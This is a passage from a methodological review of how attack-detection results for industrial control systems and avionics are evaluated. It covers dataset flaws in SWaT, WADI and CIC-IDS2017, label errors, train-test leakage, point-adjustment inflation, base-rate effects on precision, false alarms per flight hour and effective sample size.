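The number of attacks depends on how one counts. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) lists 35 separate anomalous stretches in SWaT and 14 in WADI. The longest in SWaT lasts about ten hours (35,900 samples at one per second) and contains 66% of all the attack samples. The detection rate by sample would therefore be 66% for a detector that caught only that stretch and 34% for one that caught all the others.

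### Where the normal data came from

SWaT's normal week and its attack days are separate recordings, so water quality, tank levels and sensor calibration can differ between them for reasons unrelated to the attacks. If researchers take the normal test samples from one recording and the attacks from the other, a detector can tell them apart by those differences alone.

*DKD-KAN* (2026) counts 395,298 normal samples and 54,621 attack samples in the recording from the attack days. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) could have drawn its normal test windows from those normal samples, but it treats the recording as one continuous attack period and takes the windows from the last 20% of the normal week.

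*PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 91% on a test set that joined held-out normal windows to a file containing only the attack samples. Because that file leaves out the normal samples between attacks, a window can begin in one attack and end in another from hours later. The jump between the two looks abnormal whatever the attackers did. The 36 attacks create at most 35 such jumps among the 546 attack windows, so the jumps can explain only a small part of the score.

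A larger problem in the same paper is that the researchers' copy of the data probably contains the normal week twice. The paper's training, validation and held-out normal samples add up to 1,387,098, but the normal week has about 495,000 samples and the attack days have another 395,298, for a total of about 890,000. The surplus of about 497,000 is almost exactly one more normal week. If the week is duplicated, some held-out normal windows may have copies in the training set, and the detector would raise fewer false alarms on them than on new data.

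A reader with the code can check for differences between recordings by running the detector on the normal samples between attacks, leaving out the plant's recovery period after each one. If the detector raises many more alarms there than in the normal week, part of its score comes from differences between the recordings. On an avionics rig, engineers can avoid this problem by alternating normal and attack runs within each session.

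Normal data can also be too narrow. *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (Tantawy, 2022) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose feed becomes more concentrated, which changes the concentration of the product even though the flow into the reactor stays the same. If the dataset leaves out the feed concentration, a detector may mistake this harmless change for an attack. On an aircraft, gusts and ice could cause similar false alarms if the dataset leaves them out.

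Equipment faults are a harder case because they are abnormal but are not attacks. Many datasets contain only healthy operation and attacks, so they can't test whether a detector distinguishes attacks from faults. A detector that raises an alarm for all ten attacks in such a test, and for nothing else, has a precision of 100%. If the test had also included 40 sensor faults and the detector had flagged them all, its precision as an attack detector would have been 20%. Tantawy therefore asks for datasets to include every normal mode of operation and the most probable failures, each with its own label. He also recommends recording network traffic and computer logs, which can help to tell a fault from an attack. Results from a dataset without labelled faults support a claim that the detector finds abnormal behaviour, but not a claim that it detects attacks.

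Attack samples can also end up in the data that researchers treat as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies this problem on SWaT. Such contamination usually worsens the score because the detector learns to accept the attack.

### Who made the attacks and how

The simplest way to get a high detection rate is to make attacks that are easy to detect. If altitude never exceeds 41,000 feet in the normal flights and the attack sets it to 99,999, a range check would catch it.

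Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, made this test precise. They called a detection problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code, a language for numerical work, could solve it. One of their lines flags a reading x(t) when it differs from the one before by more than a fixed amount b:

|x(t) − x(t−1)| > b

Slightly longer versions compare the jump with the average and spread of recent jumps. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a Yahoo benchmark that many papers had used. Choosing b was enough for 193 of them. In about half of the examples in a NASA spacecraft dataset, the anomaly differed from normal readings by orders of magnitude.

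Wu and Keogh got the 86% by searching for the settings that solved each series, which required knowing where the anomalies were. Their result shows that a very simple rule can separate the anomalies from the rest, but someone without that knowledge might have chosen a worse b. They also point out that a detector that succeeds on easy data may still be useful. But its score on that data gives no reason to prefer it to the one-line rule.

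A fair comparison sets the simple rule's threshold from normal data alone, as for any other detector. The baseline in Boggia and colleagues' study needs no training because its anomaly score is the absolute value of the input. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector on SWaT with principal component analysis, a decades-old linear method. Principal component analysis reached an F1 of 0.651 and the paper's detector reached 0.832, a gain of 0.181.

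The industrial datasets mix easy and difficult attacks. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* deliberately leaves HAI's extreme readings in place because they are part of the attacks, and a range check would probably catch many of these attacks. About a quarter of WADI's channels hardly change in normal operation, so almost any movement in them stands out. But Kreso and colleagues describe three of WADI's 15 attacks as smaller than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

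Tantawy proposes that the attacks used to test zero-day detection should be absent from the training data and should not deviate significantly from normal behaviour. Otherwise, he argues, detecting them is trivial. This rule would exclude the attack at 99,999 feet. It also addresses a weakness in existing data. Most datasets use standard shapes such as a step, a pulse or a ramp regardless of the plant, whereas an attacker would shape the false signal to suit the system and its detector.

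The rule is too strict as a description of real attacks, though, because some have obvious effects. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Tantawy himself describes an attacker who reports dangerous readings from a safe plant so that the operators shut it down. That attack works only if the readings look abnormal. A false engine-fire warning in a cockpit would work in the same way, and a good detector would catch it. Wu and Keogh kept some easy anomalies in their own benchmark because real systems produce them, for example by storing missing values as −9999.

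The rule also does not define "deviate." The frozen altitude reading described earlier is subtle for a detector that checks one signal at a time but obvious for one that compares altitude with vertical speed.

It is therefore better to keep the gross attacks and report separately how the detector does on attacks that a simple check misses. For example, if a detector catches 93 of 100 attacks, including all 90 that a range check catches, it caught only three of the ten that the range check missed, or 30%.

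An attack of realistic size can still carry a trace of the tool that made it. A script may send its false messages at exactly 10-millisecond intervals, while a real unit's timing varies by a few microseconds. A simulator may produce altitudes without noise, or with six decimal places where the real altimeter gives one. The detector can learn to recognise the trace and catch every attack from that tool, then fail when someone else carries out the same attack. Wu and Keogh give the analogy of a single line of code that perfectly separates photographs of two mosquito species. A sensible reader would suspect that one set was in JPEG format and the other in GIF.

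In network data, the attacking computer's address is an obvious trace, so Zaro removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps from the CIC-IDS2017 office-network data before training. Traces in timing or number format are harder to spot by eye. Engineers can expose them with a sham attack, in which they run the injection tool but have it pass on the true values. If the detector raises an alarm, it is reacting to the tool. A second team can also write its own tool for the same attack and see whether the detection rate holds.

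The dataset must also record what the attacked system would have received. When an attacker hides a dangerous pressure behind a false normal reading, the operators and the detector both get the false reading, and Tantawy says the dataset must log it. If the testbed instead logs the true pressure from a separate sensor, the detector gets evidence that an attack would hide from it in real use.

### How the labels were set

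Each sample in the test has a label marking it as part of an attack or not. The labels may come from the attack script's log, a person looking at the data, or a rule. Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score, and they can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

Wu and Keogh found errors in every benchmark they examined. In one NASA series, a signal freezes three times in almost the same way, but the labels mark only one as an anomaly. A detector that found all three would be scored as having two false positives. In a series of New York taxi demand with five labelled anomalies, they identified at least seven more events that deserved a label, including Independence Day. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the people who labelled the data may have known things that the published files don't show. Still, a perfect score against such labels is suspicious, because the detector would have had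 to reproduce the mistakes.

Labels that come from a rule can make a test circular. *Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a small neural network for industrial controllers and reports an F1 of 0.981 on SWaT. It replaces the dataset's attack labels with labels from three rules. A sample is anomalous if a pump is on but the tank level stays still, if a valve is open but there is almost no flow, or if a sensor does not react when a pump or valve changes state. The rules use four named signals, three of which are among the network's ten inputs. The network therefore learned to reproduce rules that the controller could have run directly, and those rules would score perfectly by definition.

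The share of anomalies also shows that these labels don't mark attacks. Joshi and colleagues tested the network on WADI data in which 60% of the samples are labelled anomalous, compared with 6% under WADI's own labels. A detector that raised an alarm on every sample would have scored an F1 of 0.75 on this data. The researchers openly define an anomaly as a break in cause and effect, which may also come from a fault. Their result shows that a small network can learn cause-and-effect rules and run on a controller, but it doesn't give a detection rate for attacks.

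Zaro recounts that Engelen and colleagues documented systematic errors in CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset, and released corrected data. The errors affected both how software grouped packets into flows and how those flows were labelled. Grouping errors can easily create an artefact. If the software closes a flow too early, the leftover packets become a second flow with the same attack label, and a detector can raise its score by recognising these leftover flows.

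A later team measured how common the errors were in several datasets and released improved versions. Lanvin and colleagues then showed that such errors change reported detection performance substantially. Figures from the original and corrected releases are therefore not comparable, so readers need to know which release a paper used, and the name "CIC-IDS2017" alone doesn't identify it. The improved release also labels some flows "Attempted". Zaro counted these as normal, on the advice of the release's creators. Counting them as attacks would change the detection rate for the same detector.

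The dataset was still easy after the corrections. Zaro's detectors scored almost perfectly on familiar attack families using the improved release, after he had removed duplicates. He calls those scores a ceiling because flows from the same attack session have almost identical statistics, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets.

### How the data were split

Leakage occurs when information about the test set reaches the detector during training. Its simplest form is an exact copy of a sample in both the training and test sets. Zaro removed 18% of the flows in the improved CIC-IDS2017 release (384,774 of 2,099,971), and nearly all of those removed were exact duplicates. If researchers leave duplicates in and randomly assign 70% of the samples to training, a test sample with one other copy has a 70% chance of having that copy in the training set. With four other copies,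 the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 99%.

Duplicates can be legitimate, because a data bus on a fixed schedule repeats many messages exactly. Deleting every copy would misrepresent normal traffic. Researchers can instead assign each whole recording to either the training set or the test set, and report how many test samples also occur in the training data.

Near-copies are harder to count. Most detectors of physical anomalies judge a window of consecutive samples, and successive windows overlap. Suppose a test has 36 attacks, as SWaT does, but each lasts exactly ten minutes with one sample per second. If researchers start a new 60-sample window every 10 samples, each attack gives (600 − 60)/10 + 1 = 55 windows, or 1,980 in all.

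They then randomly assign 70% of the windows to the training set and test on the other 594. Each attack has about 38 windows in training, so none of the 36 attacks is new to the detector. A window in the middle of an attack shares 50 of its 60 samples with each neighbouring window. The chance that both neighbours are in the test set is about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so about 91% of these test windows have a near-copy in training. Windows at the ends of attacks have only one neighbour, which lowers the overall average to about 90%.

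Now suppose the detector recognises every window that has a near-copy in training. On the rest it does as well as it would on a new attack, catching a share g. Its detection rate on the random split is

0.90 + 0.10 × g

If the researchers instead split by attack, with 25 attacks for training and 11 for testing, no test window shares a sample with the training data, and the detection rate is g.

| Detector | Split by attack | Random split of windows |
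|---|---|---|
| Only memorises | 0% | 90% |
| Catches some new attacks | 40% | 94% |
| Catches most new attacks | 80% | 98% |

The random split shrinks the difference from 80 percentage points to 8 and makes the detector that learned nothing look good. The loss is usually smaller in practice, because few detectors only memorise. It was 14 points in the earlier comparison of random splits and whole recordings.

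A detector that trains only on normal data cannot memorise attacks, but overlapping normal windows still make its false-positive rate look too low. For either kind of detector, researchers should divide the recordings before cutting them into windows. Tantawy recommends labelling every sample with the number of the attack it belongs to. Without that number, nobody can check the split or redo it by attack.

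Test data can also leak through the threshold, as in the four published detectors whose code set it using the labels of the test attacks. The leak is less obvious in time-series papers. Boggia and colleagues describe a common method that estimates what fraction of samples are anomalous and sets the threshold to flag that fraction. On SWaT the right fraction is about 12%, which researchers know only because they have the labels. The same method would flag about 12% of the samples on a flight without an attack.

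Kreso and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold on attack-free validation data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they also plot the F1 score for different window lengths on validation folds, which must have contained attacks for the score to be meaningful. The score varied by no more than 5%, so the choice of window probably helped little, but the paper's use of "validation" for data both with and without attacks is worth checking.

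Test data can also reach the detector through scaling. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) rescales each series by its mean and standard deviation over the whole recording. The paper says that it studies detection after the event. A detector in flight cannot use data from later in the flight, so such a result does not carry over to it.

### What newer benchmarks changed

Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon the Yahoo and NASA benchmarks and two other popular ones, and released the UCR Anomaly Archive as a replacement. Each test series in it has exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. Wu and Keogh often used a second measurement to avoid guessing at the labels. For example, they labeled one pulse sensor series by finding the only abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time. They also made artificial anomalies, such as by replacing one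 right footstep with a left one in data from a person with an uneven gait.

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real recordings usually have several anomalies, so marking only the most prominent leaves others labelled as normal. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the series for wrong labels, too many anomalies and anomalies that cluster at the end, where a detector could find them by guessing. The benchmark reserves a separate set of series for tuning. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) notes that the file lists for tuning and final scoring are fixed, so researchers who follow them cannot tune on the series that give the final score. On this cleaner data, simple statistical methods often did better than neural networks, although neural networks showed promise on series with several signals.

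The cleaning may itself have introduced a bias. To extract extra single-signal series from larger datasets, Liu and Paparrizos ran several detectors and kept series on which the best one scored well. This removes bad labels, but it can also remove anomalies that no current detector finds, the kind a subtle new attack would produce. They did allow for correctly labelled anomalies that are hard to detect, so some of these should remain.

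In *TAB*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed the evaluation procedures of 100 recent studies. More than half used at most four multi-signal datasets. Some took their validation data from the test set, and some dropped the last incomplete batch of test samples, so detectors were not tested on exactly the same data. Others used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any point in it. *TAB* runs every method through the same program on 29 multi-signal datasets and 1,635 single-signal series.

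A good result on either benchmark is better evidence than one on the old Yahoo data, because the researchers had less freedom to choose the split and the threshold. But both benchmarks consist of existing recordings, so using them does not change how the attacks were produced. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) notes that TSB-AD has no labels for individual signals, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector identifies the sensor under attack. To judge an avionics detector, a reader still needs the laboratory's own account of its rig, injection tool and recording sessions.

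## From a percentage to alarms per flight

In the SWaT recordings, about one sample in eight belongs to an attack. Nobody knows the share for aircraft in service, but it must be far smaller, because almost all flights are free of attacks. A detector's accuracy and precision depend on how common attacks are, so the values measured in the test don't apply to the aircraft. Its detection rate and false-positive rate can still apply if conditions stay the same.

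### One attack in 100,000 flights

A hypothetical fleet makes 100,000 two-hour flights, and one of them comes under attack for ten minutes. The onboard detector makes one decision per second, flagging 99% of the seconds under attack and 1% of the normal ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds | 594 | 6 | 600 |
| Normal seconds | 7,199,994 | 712,799,406 | 719,999,400 |

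With 3,600 decisions an hour, a false-positive rate of 1% means 36 false alarms per flight hour, or one every 100 seconds. The fleet gets about 7.2 million false alarms and 594 true ones. Precision is therefore about 0.008%, which means roughly one alarm in 12,000 is real.

The detector's accuracy is still 99%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be the better choice by that measure, because it would be wrong only for the 600 attack seconds out of 720 million, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9999%.

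Bayes' rule gives the precision for any mix of attacks and normal data. Let π be the base rate (the share of samples that belong to attacks), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Attack samples with an alarm make up πd of all samples, and normal samples with an alarm make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the first as a share of both:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the fleet, π is 600 / 720,000,000, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, which gives

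precision = 0.000000825 / (0.000000825 + 0.01) ≈ 0.00008

When attacks are this rare, precision is close to πd/f. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would increase precision by about one part in a hundred, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would make precision almost ten times as high.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the detector catches all 20 records, only 66% of its alarms are real when it falsely flags one normal record in 100,000, and about 2% are real when it falsely flags one in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70% matters much less, because 58% of alarms are still real at the lower false-positive rate. Axelsson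 concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance.

Studies of operators in power stations and factories also suggested to him that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, though he knew of no similar experiments on intrusion detection.

Axelsson called his base rate subjective, and one attack in 100,000 flights is also a guess. The invented detector's precision would be 0.8% with one attack in 1,000 flights and 7.6% with one in 100, so most alarms would be false even if attacks were far more common than guessed. The rate of 36 false alarms per flight hour doesn't depend on the guess, which makes it a better figure to report than precision.

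As attacks become rarer, a detector's accuracy can rise while its precision falls. *From Patterns to Threats* (Ogunsusi, 2023) reports 92% accuracy for an autoencoder tested on network traffic from industrial devices. The autoencoder detected only 73% of the attack samples, which made up 27.2% of the data, and its false-positive rate was 1.1%. If attacks made up one sample in 1,000 and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 98.8% while precision would fall from 96% to 6%.

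### What a flight can tolerate

The required false-positive rate can also be calculated from the number of false alarms an airline will accept. One false alarm per 1,000 flight hours means one in 3.6 million decisions, or a false-positive rate of about 2.8 in ten million. That is about 36,000 times lower than 1%.

The invented fleet flies 200,000 hours, so it would still get 200 false alarms for its one attack. Precision would look good if each second of alarm were counted separately, at 75%, because there would be 594 true alarms and 200 false ones. But the crews would deal with 201 incidents, and only one would be real.

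How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A false entry in a maintenance log does little harm, although someone has to read it. A false cockpit warning distracts the crew, perhaps during an approach. If an alarm makes the aircraft disregard a sensor, a false alarm discards good data. A detector proposed for automatic response therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one proposed for logging.

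Engineers can fairly object that no sensible system would send every flagged second to the cockpit. It would merge neighbouring alarms into one, and it might wait for several flagged seconds in a row. The gain is enormous if errors in different seconds are independent. For the invented detector, and for a weaker one that flags only half of the attack seconds, the averages are:

| Flagged seconds required in a row | Time between false alarms | Time to alarm, 99% of attack seconds flagged | Time to alarm, 50% flagged |
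|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 281 hours | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 28,000 hours | 4 seconds | 30 seconds |

Requiring four in a row would easily meet the target of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. It would add about three seconds of delay for the stronger detector and 28 for the weaker one, and neither could catch an attack that lasted three seconds.

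Errors in neighbouring seconds are rarely independent, though. Turbulence or a sticking sensor can make a stretch of flight look abnormal. If the 36 false alarms in an hour come as one 36-second burst, merging turns them into one alarm per hour, and requiring four in a row does not remove it. Requiring 37 in a row would remove it, but the stronger detector would then take 45 seconds on average to report an attack. Researchers therefore have to count merged alarms on continuous, attack-free recordings, because multiplying a per-second rate by itself gives a figure that may be wrong by a factor of thousands.

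Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, suppress repeats in another way. Their detector for industrial plants raises an alarm when the anomaly score jumps, so a score that stays high doesn't trigger a new alarm. They set the false-positive rate at one in 1,000 ten-second intervals, which is, by their estimate, about one false alarm every three hours. They cite a view that one false alarm in six months can be too many for a factory. Meeting that limit would require a rate near one in a million intervals, and their six days of normal data were too few to reliably set a threshold for that rate.

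### What one decision covers

A false-positive rate means little until its unit is clear. The number of false alarms per flight hour is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of decisions per hour, and that number varies enormously. Here is what 1% means for different units on an aircraft whose data bus carries 1,000 messages per second:

| Unit of decision | Decisions per flight hour | False alarms per flight hour at 1% |
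|---|---|---|
| Message | 3,600,000 | 36,000 |
| One-second sample | 3,600 | 36 |
| One-minute window | 60 | 0.6 |
| Two-hour flight | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate per flight would raise a false alarm on one flight in 100. If the 1% is per second and errors are independent, practically every two-hour flight would have a false alarm.

Windows can overlap. If a detector checks the last 60 seconds of data every second, one brief glitch can affect 60 windows. To work out alarms per hour, a reader then needs the step between windows and the rule for merging alarms, as well as the window length.

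Readers can sometimes work out an unreported false-alarm rate from the threshold rule. Bommireddy and colleagues set the threshold of their SWaT detector at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal validation data, so about 1% of normal windows should score above it. The test windows last a minute and don't overlap, which implies a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes.

The unit also affects comparisons between detectors. Bommireddy and colleagues list other detectors' F1 scores beside their own, but warn that the scores are not directly comparable. Their score is computed over windows and the others over single points, in some cases after point adjustment.

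### How point adjustment inflates a score

The idea behind point adjustment is reasonable. An operator needs only one alarm to learn of an attack, so a detector shouldn't lose marks for staying silent during the rest of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the threshold, so that every sample either has an alarm or doesn't.
2. Find each continuous stretch of samples labelled as an attack.
3. If at least one sample in the stretch has an alarm, treat all samples in the stretch as if they had one.
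4. Calculate precision, recall and F1 from the changed alarms.

The third step turns one lucky hit into hundreds of true positives, while each false alarm still counts as one false positive. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random anomaly scores can match the best published detectors under this procedure.

Consider a test of 10,000 windows that contains two attacks of 600 windows each, so that 12% of the windows are attacks. A program that ignores its input raises an alarm on a random 1% of windows. The chance that it hits a given attack at least once is

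1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

It will almost surely hit both. Among the 8,800 normal windows it raises about 88 false alarms.

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 12 | 1,188 | 88 | 12% | 1% | 0.02 |
| After adjustment | 1,200 | 0 | 88 | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |

The effect depends on long attacks. If the same 1,200 attack windows formed 120 attacks of ten windows each, the program would hit only about 10% of the attacks, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.16.

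On the SWaT dataset, which has long attacks, Kim and colleagues got an F1 of 0.969 from random anomaly scores with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. A detector that raised an alarm on every sample would also get about 0.216. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors even without point adjustment, so a score isn't evidence of skill just because it is unadjusted.

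Several repairs keep the original idea but limit the inflation. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score that counts an attack as detected if at least one alarm occurs during it. The score combines recall per attack with unadjusted precision per sample. The random program's precision stays at 12%, so it scores 0.21 instead of 0.96. Another variant counts an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within its first few time steps. With a limit of ten windows, the random program would get credit for about one attack in ten.

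Kim and colleagues proposed to adjust an attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. At 20%, the random program would need 120 hits in one attack, which is practically impossible. But the rule also penalises a detector built to raise only one prompt alarm, such as Koistinen and colleagues' detector.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random or similarly uninformed scores can still do well on the newer measures. The main test used 250 series from the UCR archive. Lyu counted a measure as having failed on a series if an uninformed score reached 90% of the best result among six real detectors. With a single random attempt, none of the newer measures failed on more than 11% of series.

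The result changed when Lyu kept only the best of several random attempts, as researchers do when they train a model with several seeds and report the highest score. Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly, was fooled on a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98% after 41. Measures based on the area under the ROC curve were fooled on a quarter after nine to 11 attempts. Most of those based on precision and recall stayed below 15%, because the precision of random alarms can't be much higher than the share of anomalies in the data. It therefore matters how many runs a score was picked from. Even a measure that luck rarely inflates depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so it can't replace a count of alarms per flight hour.

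### Counting attacks instead of samples

The obvious alternative is to count each attack once, as either caught or missed. Koistinen and colleagues did this on SWaT, where they count 41 attacks, and the ranking by F1 fell apart:

| Detector and threshold rule | F1 by sample | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, threshold with the highest F1 | 0.72 | 0.003 | 5 |
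| Their network, threshold with the highest F1 | 0.77 | 0.004 | 15 |
| Their network, threshold from normal data | 0.03 | 0.001 | 20 |

The autoencoder's F1 was nearly as high as their network's, though it caught a third as many attacks. The scores are close because most of SWaT's attack samples come from a single ten-hour attack. That attack disturbs the whole plant, so it is easy to detect, and any detector that catches it gets a respectable F1.

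When the threshold was set using normal data, the same network caught five more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, yet its F1 dropped to 0.03. At this setting, it reacts to jumps in the score and leaves most samples of a long attack unflagged. F1 is calculated per sample, so each unflagged sample counts as a miss, even though an operator would already have had the alarm.

Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, found the same split on data from an embedded computer for public transport. An XGBoost detector had an accuracy of 92.7% and an F1 of 0.952 but caught only half of the attack sequences (single runs of an attack). This was possible because three of the dataset's six attack types account for 42% of the sequences but under 2% of the attack samples, and XGBoost detected almost none of those samples. Most of the other attack samples came from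 flooding attacks.

A per-sample percentage can also understate how many faults a detector catches. On a second dataset of faults, from a small networked device, XGBoost flagged only 31% of the samples from one type of fault but caught 84% of its occurrences. The 84% is the relevant figure for a crew that needs one warning.

Puccetti and Ceccarelli capped the false-positive rate at 1% for these results, but the formula printed in their paper is FP / (TP + FP), which is the share of alarms that are false. In flight, that share is very different from the usual false-positive rate. In the invented fleet, if a detector falsely flags 1% of normal seconds, more than 99.99% of its alarms are false.

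Counting by attack also has weaknesses. The longer an attack lasts, the more likely a detector is to raise an alarm during it by chance. The random program in the earlier example would catch 99.8% of ten-minute attacks if it made one decision per second. Koistinen and colleagues' detector caught nine attacks using only summaries of network traffic, but its alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers, and they concluded that it had caught the attacks by luck.

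Merging consecutive alerts into one alarm can hide false alarms. A detector that sounds continuously from take-off to landing raises one merged alarm per flight and catches every attack. If researchers count that alarm as a true positive on each attacked flight, and test no other flights, the detector has perfect precision and recall. To reveal this flaw, they also need to test attack-free flights and report how long alarms last.

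A false-positive rate per event is also arbitrary, because an hour without an attack could count as one normal event or as 60. Counting false alarms per hour avoids this problem.

Finally, researchers have to decide which alarms belong to an attack. Koistinen and colleagues counted an alarm at 12:00:40 as detecting an attack labelled as starting at 12:00:55, because the alarm pointed to the right sensor. The alarm may appear early because they grouped samples into ten-second intervals. But a rule that accepts alarms shortly before an attack will also accept some that occur by coincidence, so researchers should set the time tolerance before the test and report it.

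### Time to alarm and time to harm

Every score described so far, except the variant with a time limit, counts an alarm as a detection even if it comes after the damage. In one SWaT attack, a pressure sensor gave a false reading for 16 minutes. Koistinen and colleagues' table of individual attacks lists the alarm at about 14 minutes after the start, but another passage gives seven. The alarm for an attack on a tank-level sensor took 38 minutes, while other alarms came immediately.

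Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm it causes. To be useful, it has to satisfy

detection delay + response time < time to harm

Suppose a false altitude reading drifts away from the true altitude by 2 feet per second. A detector that compares it with another sensor and raises an alarm when the two differ by 60 feet will do so after 30 seconds. If an error of 300 feet is dangerous, harm begins after 150 seconds, so the crew has 120 seconds to respond. But if an attacker sends a false elevator command just before touchdown, harm may follow within two or three seconds, and a detector with the same 30-second delay is useless. Researchers therefore have to estimate the time to harm for each attack and phase of flight instead of setting one acceptable delay for all attacks.

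Some delay comes from the physics, because an attack that begins gently leaves no visible trace at first. Koistinen and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't be penalized for missing samples that still look normal. That is fair for a score that counts samples, but an alarm is still too late if harm has become unavoidable by the time the trace appears.

A lower threshold usually shortens the delay and adds false alarms. Puccetti and Ceccarelli therefore plot average delay against the false-positive rate, and mark the share of sequences caught at each point. The average alone can mislead because it leaves out missed attacks. For example, a detector might catch two attacks after two seconds each and miss a third. If a lower threshold lets it catch the third after 20 seconds, its average delay rises from two seconds to eight, although the detector has improved. Puccetti and Ceccarelli saw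 such rises in their results.

A detector can be scored by the share of all attacks it catches before a deadline, which counts both missed attacks and late alarms as failures. Puccetti and Ceccarelli assume that the device in their fault dataset fails five seconds after a fault begins, so five seconds is a natural deadline. To make the faults easier to detect, they also inserted extra copies of each abnormal data point and moved the later timestamps back, so delays measured on the altered data can't be taken as delays on the real device.

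### The figures to report

Four results, all from the same detector at the same threshold, would let a reader judge what a percentage means on board:

| Figure | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of attacks made | The result for each attack family, and which alarms count as belonging to an attack |
| False alarms per flight hour | The attack-free hours recorded, the merging rule and how long alarms last |
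| Detection delay | The delay for each attack, and the share caught before the estimated time to harm |
| Threshold rule | The data behind the threshold, and whether researchers fixed it before the test |

Both counts need their totals, because three false alarms in ten hours and three in 10,000 hours support very different claims.

The threshold rule belongs in the table because a common choice, the threshold with the highest F1, depends on the share of attacks in the tuning data. Ogunsusi used this rule on validation data with 27.2% attacks. Suppose a detector can run at either of two thresholds:

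| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 with 27% attacks | F1 with 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Tuning on the first mix selects the low threshold, which at one decision per second gives 180 false alarms per flight hour. The high threshold gives 3.6. Both rates are too high for a cockpit. It is better to start from the number of false alarms that the crew or maintenance staff can accept, set the threshold to stay within that number on attack-free flights, and then measure how many attacks the detector still catches in time.

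## How many attacks and flight hours the figure rests on

If an attack lasts ten minutes and a detector makes one decision per second, the test contains 600 attack samples but only one attack. The samples resemble one another, so a detector that flags the first hundred will probably flag most of the rest. The WADI dataset has about 10,000 attack samples from 14 or 15 attacks. The reliability of a percentage therefore depends on the number of attacks and flight hours, and the number of samples can be almost irrelevant.

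### From samples to independent trials

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the correlated samples do. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial that draws mainly on medical data, give the usual approximation:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of samples, m is the number of samples per attack, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on samples from the same attack. The effective sample size is n if ρ is 0, but only the number of attacks if ρ is 1, because the detector then catches either all the samples from an attack or none of them.

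Suppose a test has 36 attacks of 600 windows each, or 21,600 windows, and ρ is 0.9. Then

21,600 / (1 + 599 × 0.9) = 21,600 / 540.1 ≈ 40

The test provides about as much information as 40 independent trials. If the detector flagged 80% of the windows, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about half a point if all 21,600 windows were independent. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 355.

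Researchers rarely know ρ precisely, so Baygin and colleagues consider it safer to count independent units, here attacks. The formula also assumes that the attacks are roughly equal in length. In SWaT, a single attack contains 66% of the attack samples. If a detector catches or misses each attack as a whole, its detection rate by sample is as informative as a rate based on at most 2.3 equally long attacks (1 divided by the sum of the attacks' squared shares of the samples).

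*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides confidence intervals for classifier scores that allow for such clusters. These intervals become accurate as the number of clusters grows, so they may be unreliable for a test with 15 attacks.

A narrow interval may also leave out the variation between attacks. Kreso and colleagues report that their detector raised an alarm 43.5 seconds into one SWaT attack, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 seconds. They calculated the interval by recomputing the detector's threshold 100 times from resampled data. They varied the random starting weights instead for the neural networks used as comparisons. The detector's interval therefore measures how much the delay on that one attack depends on the threshold, not how long the detector would take to detect a different attack.

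### What a perfect score supports

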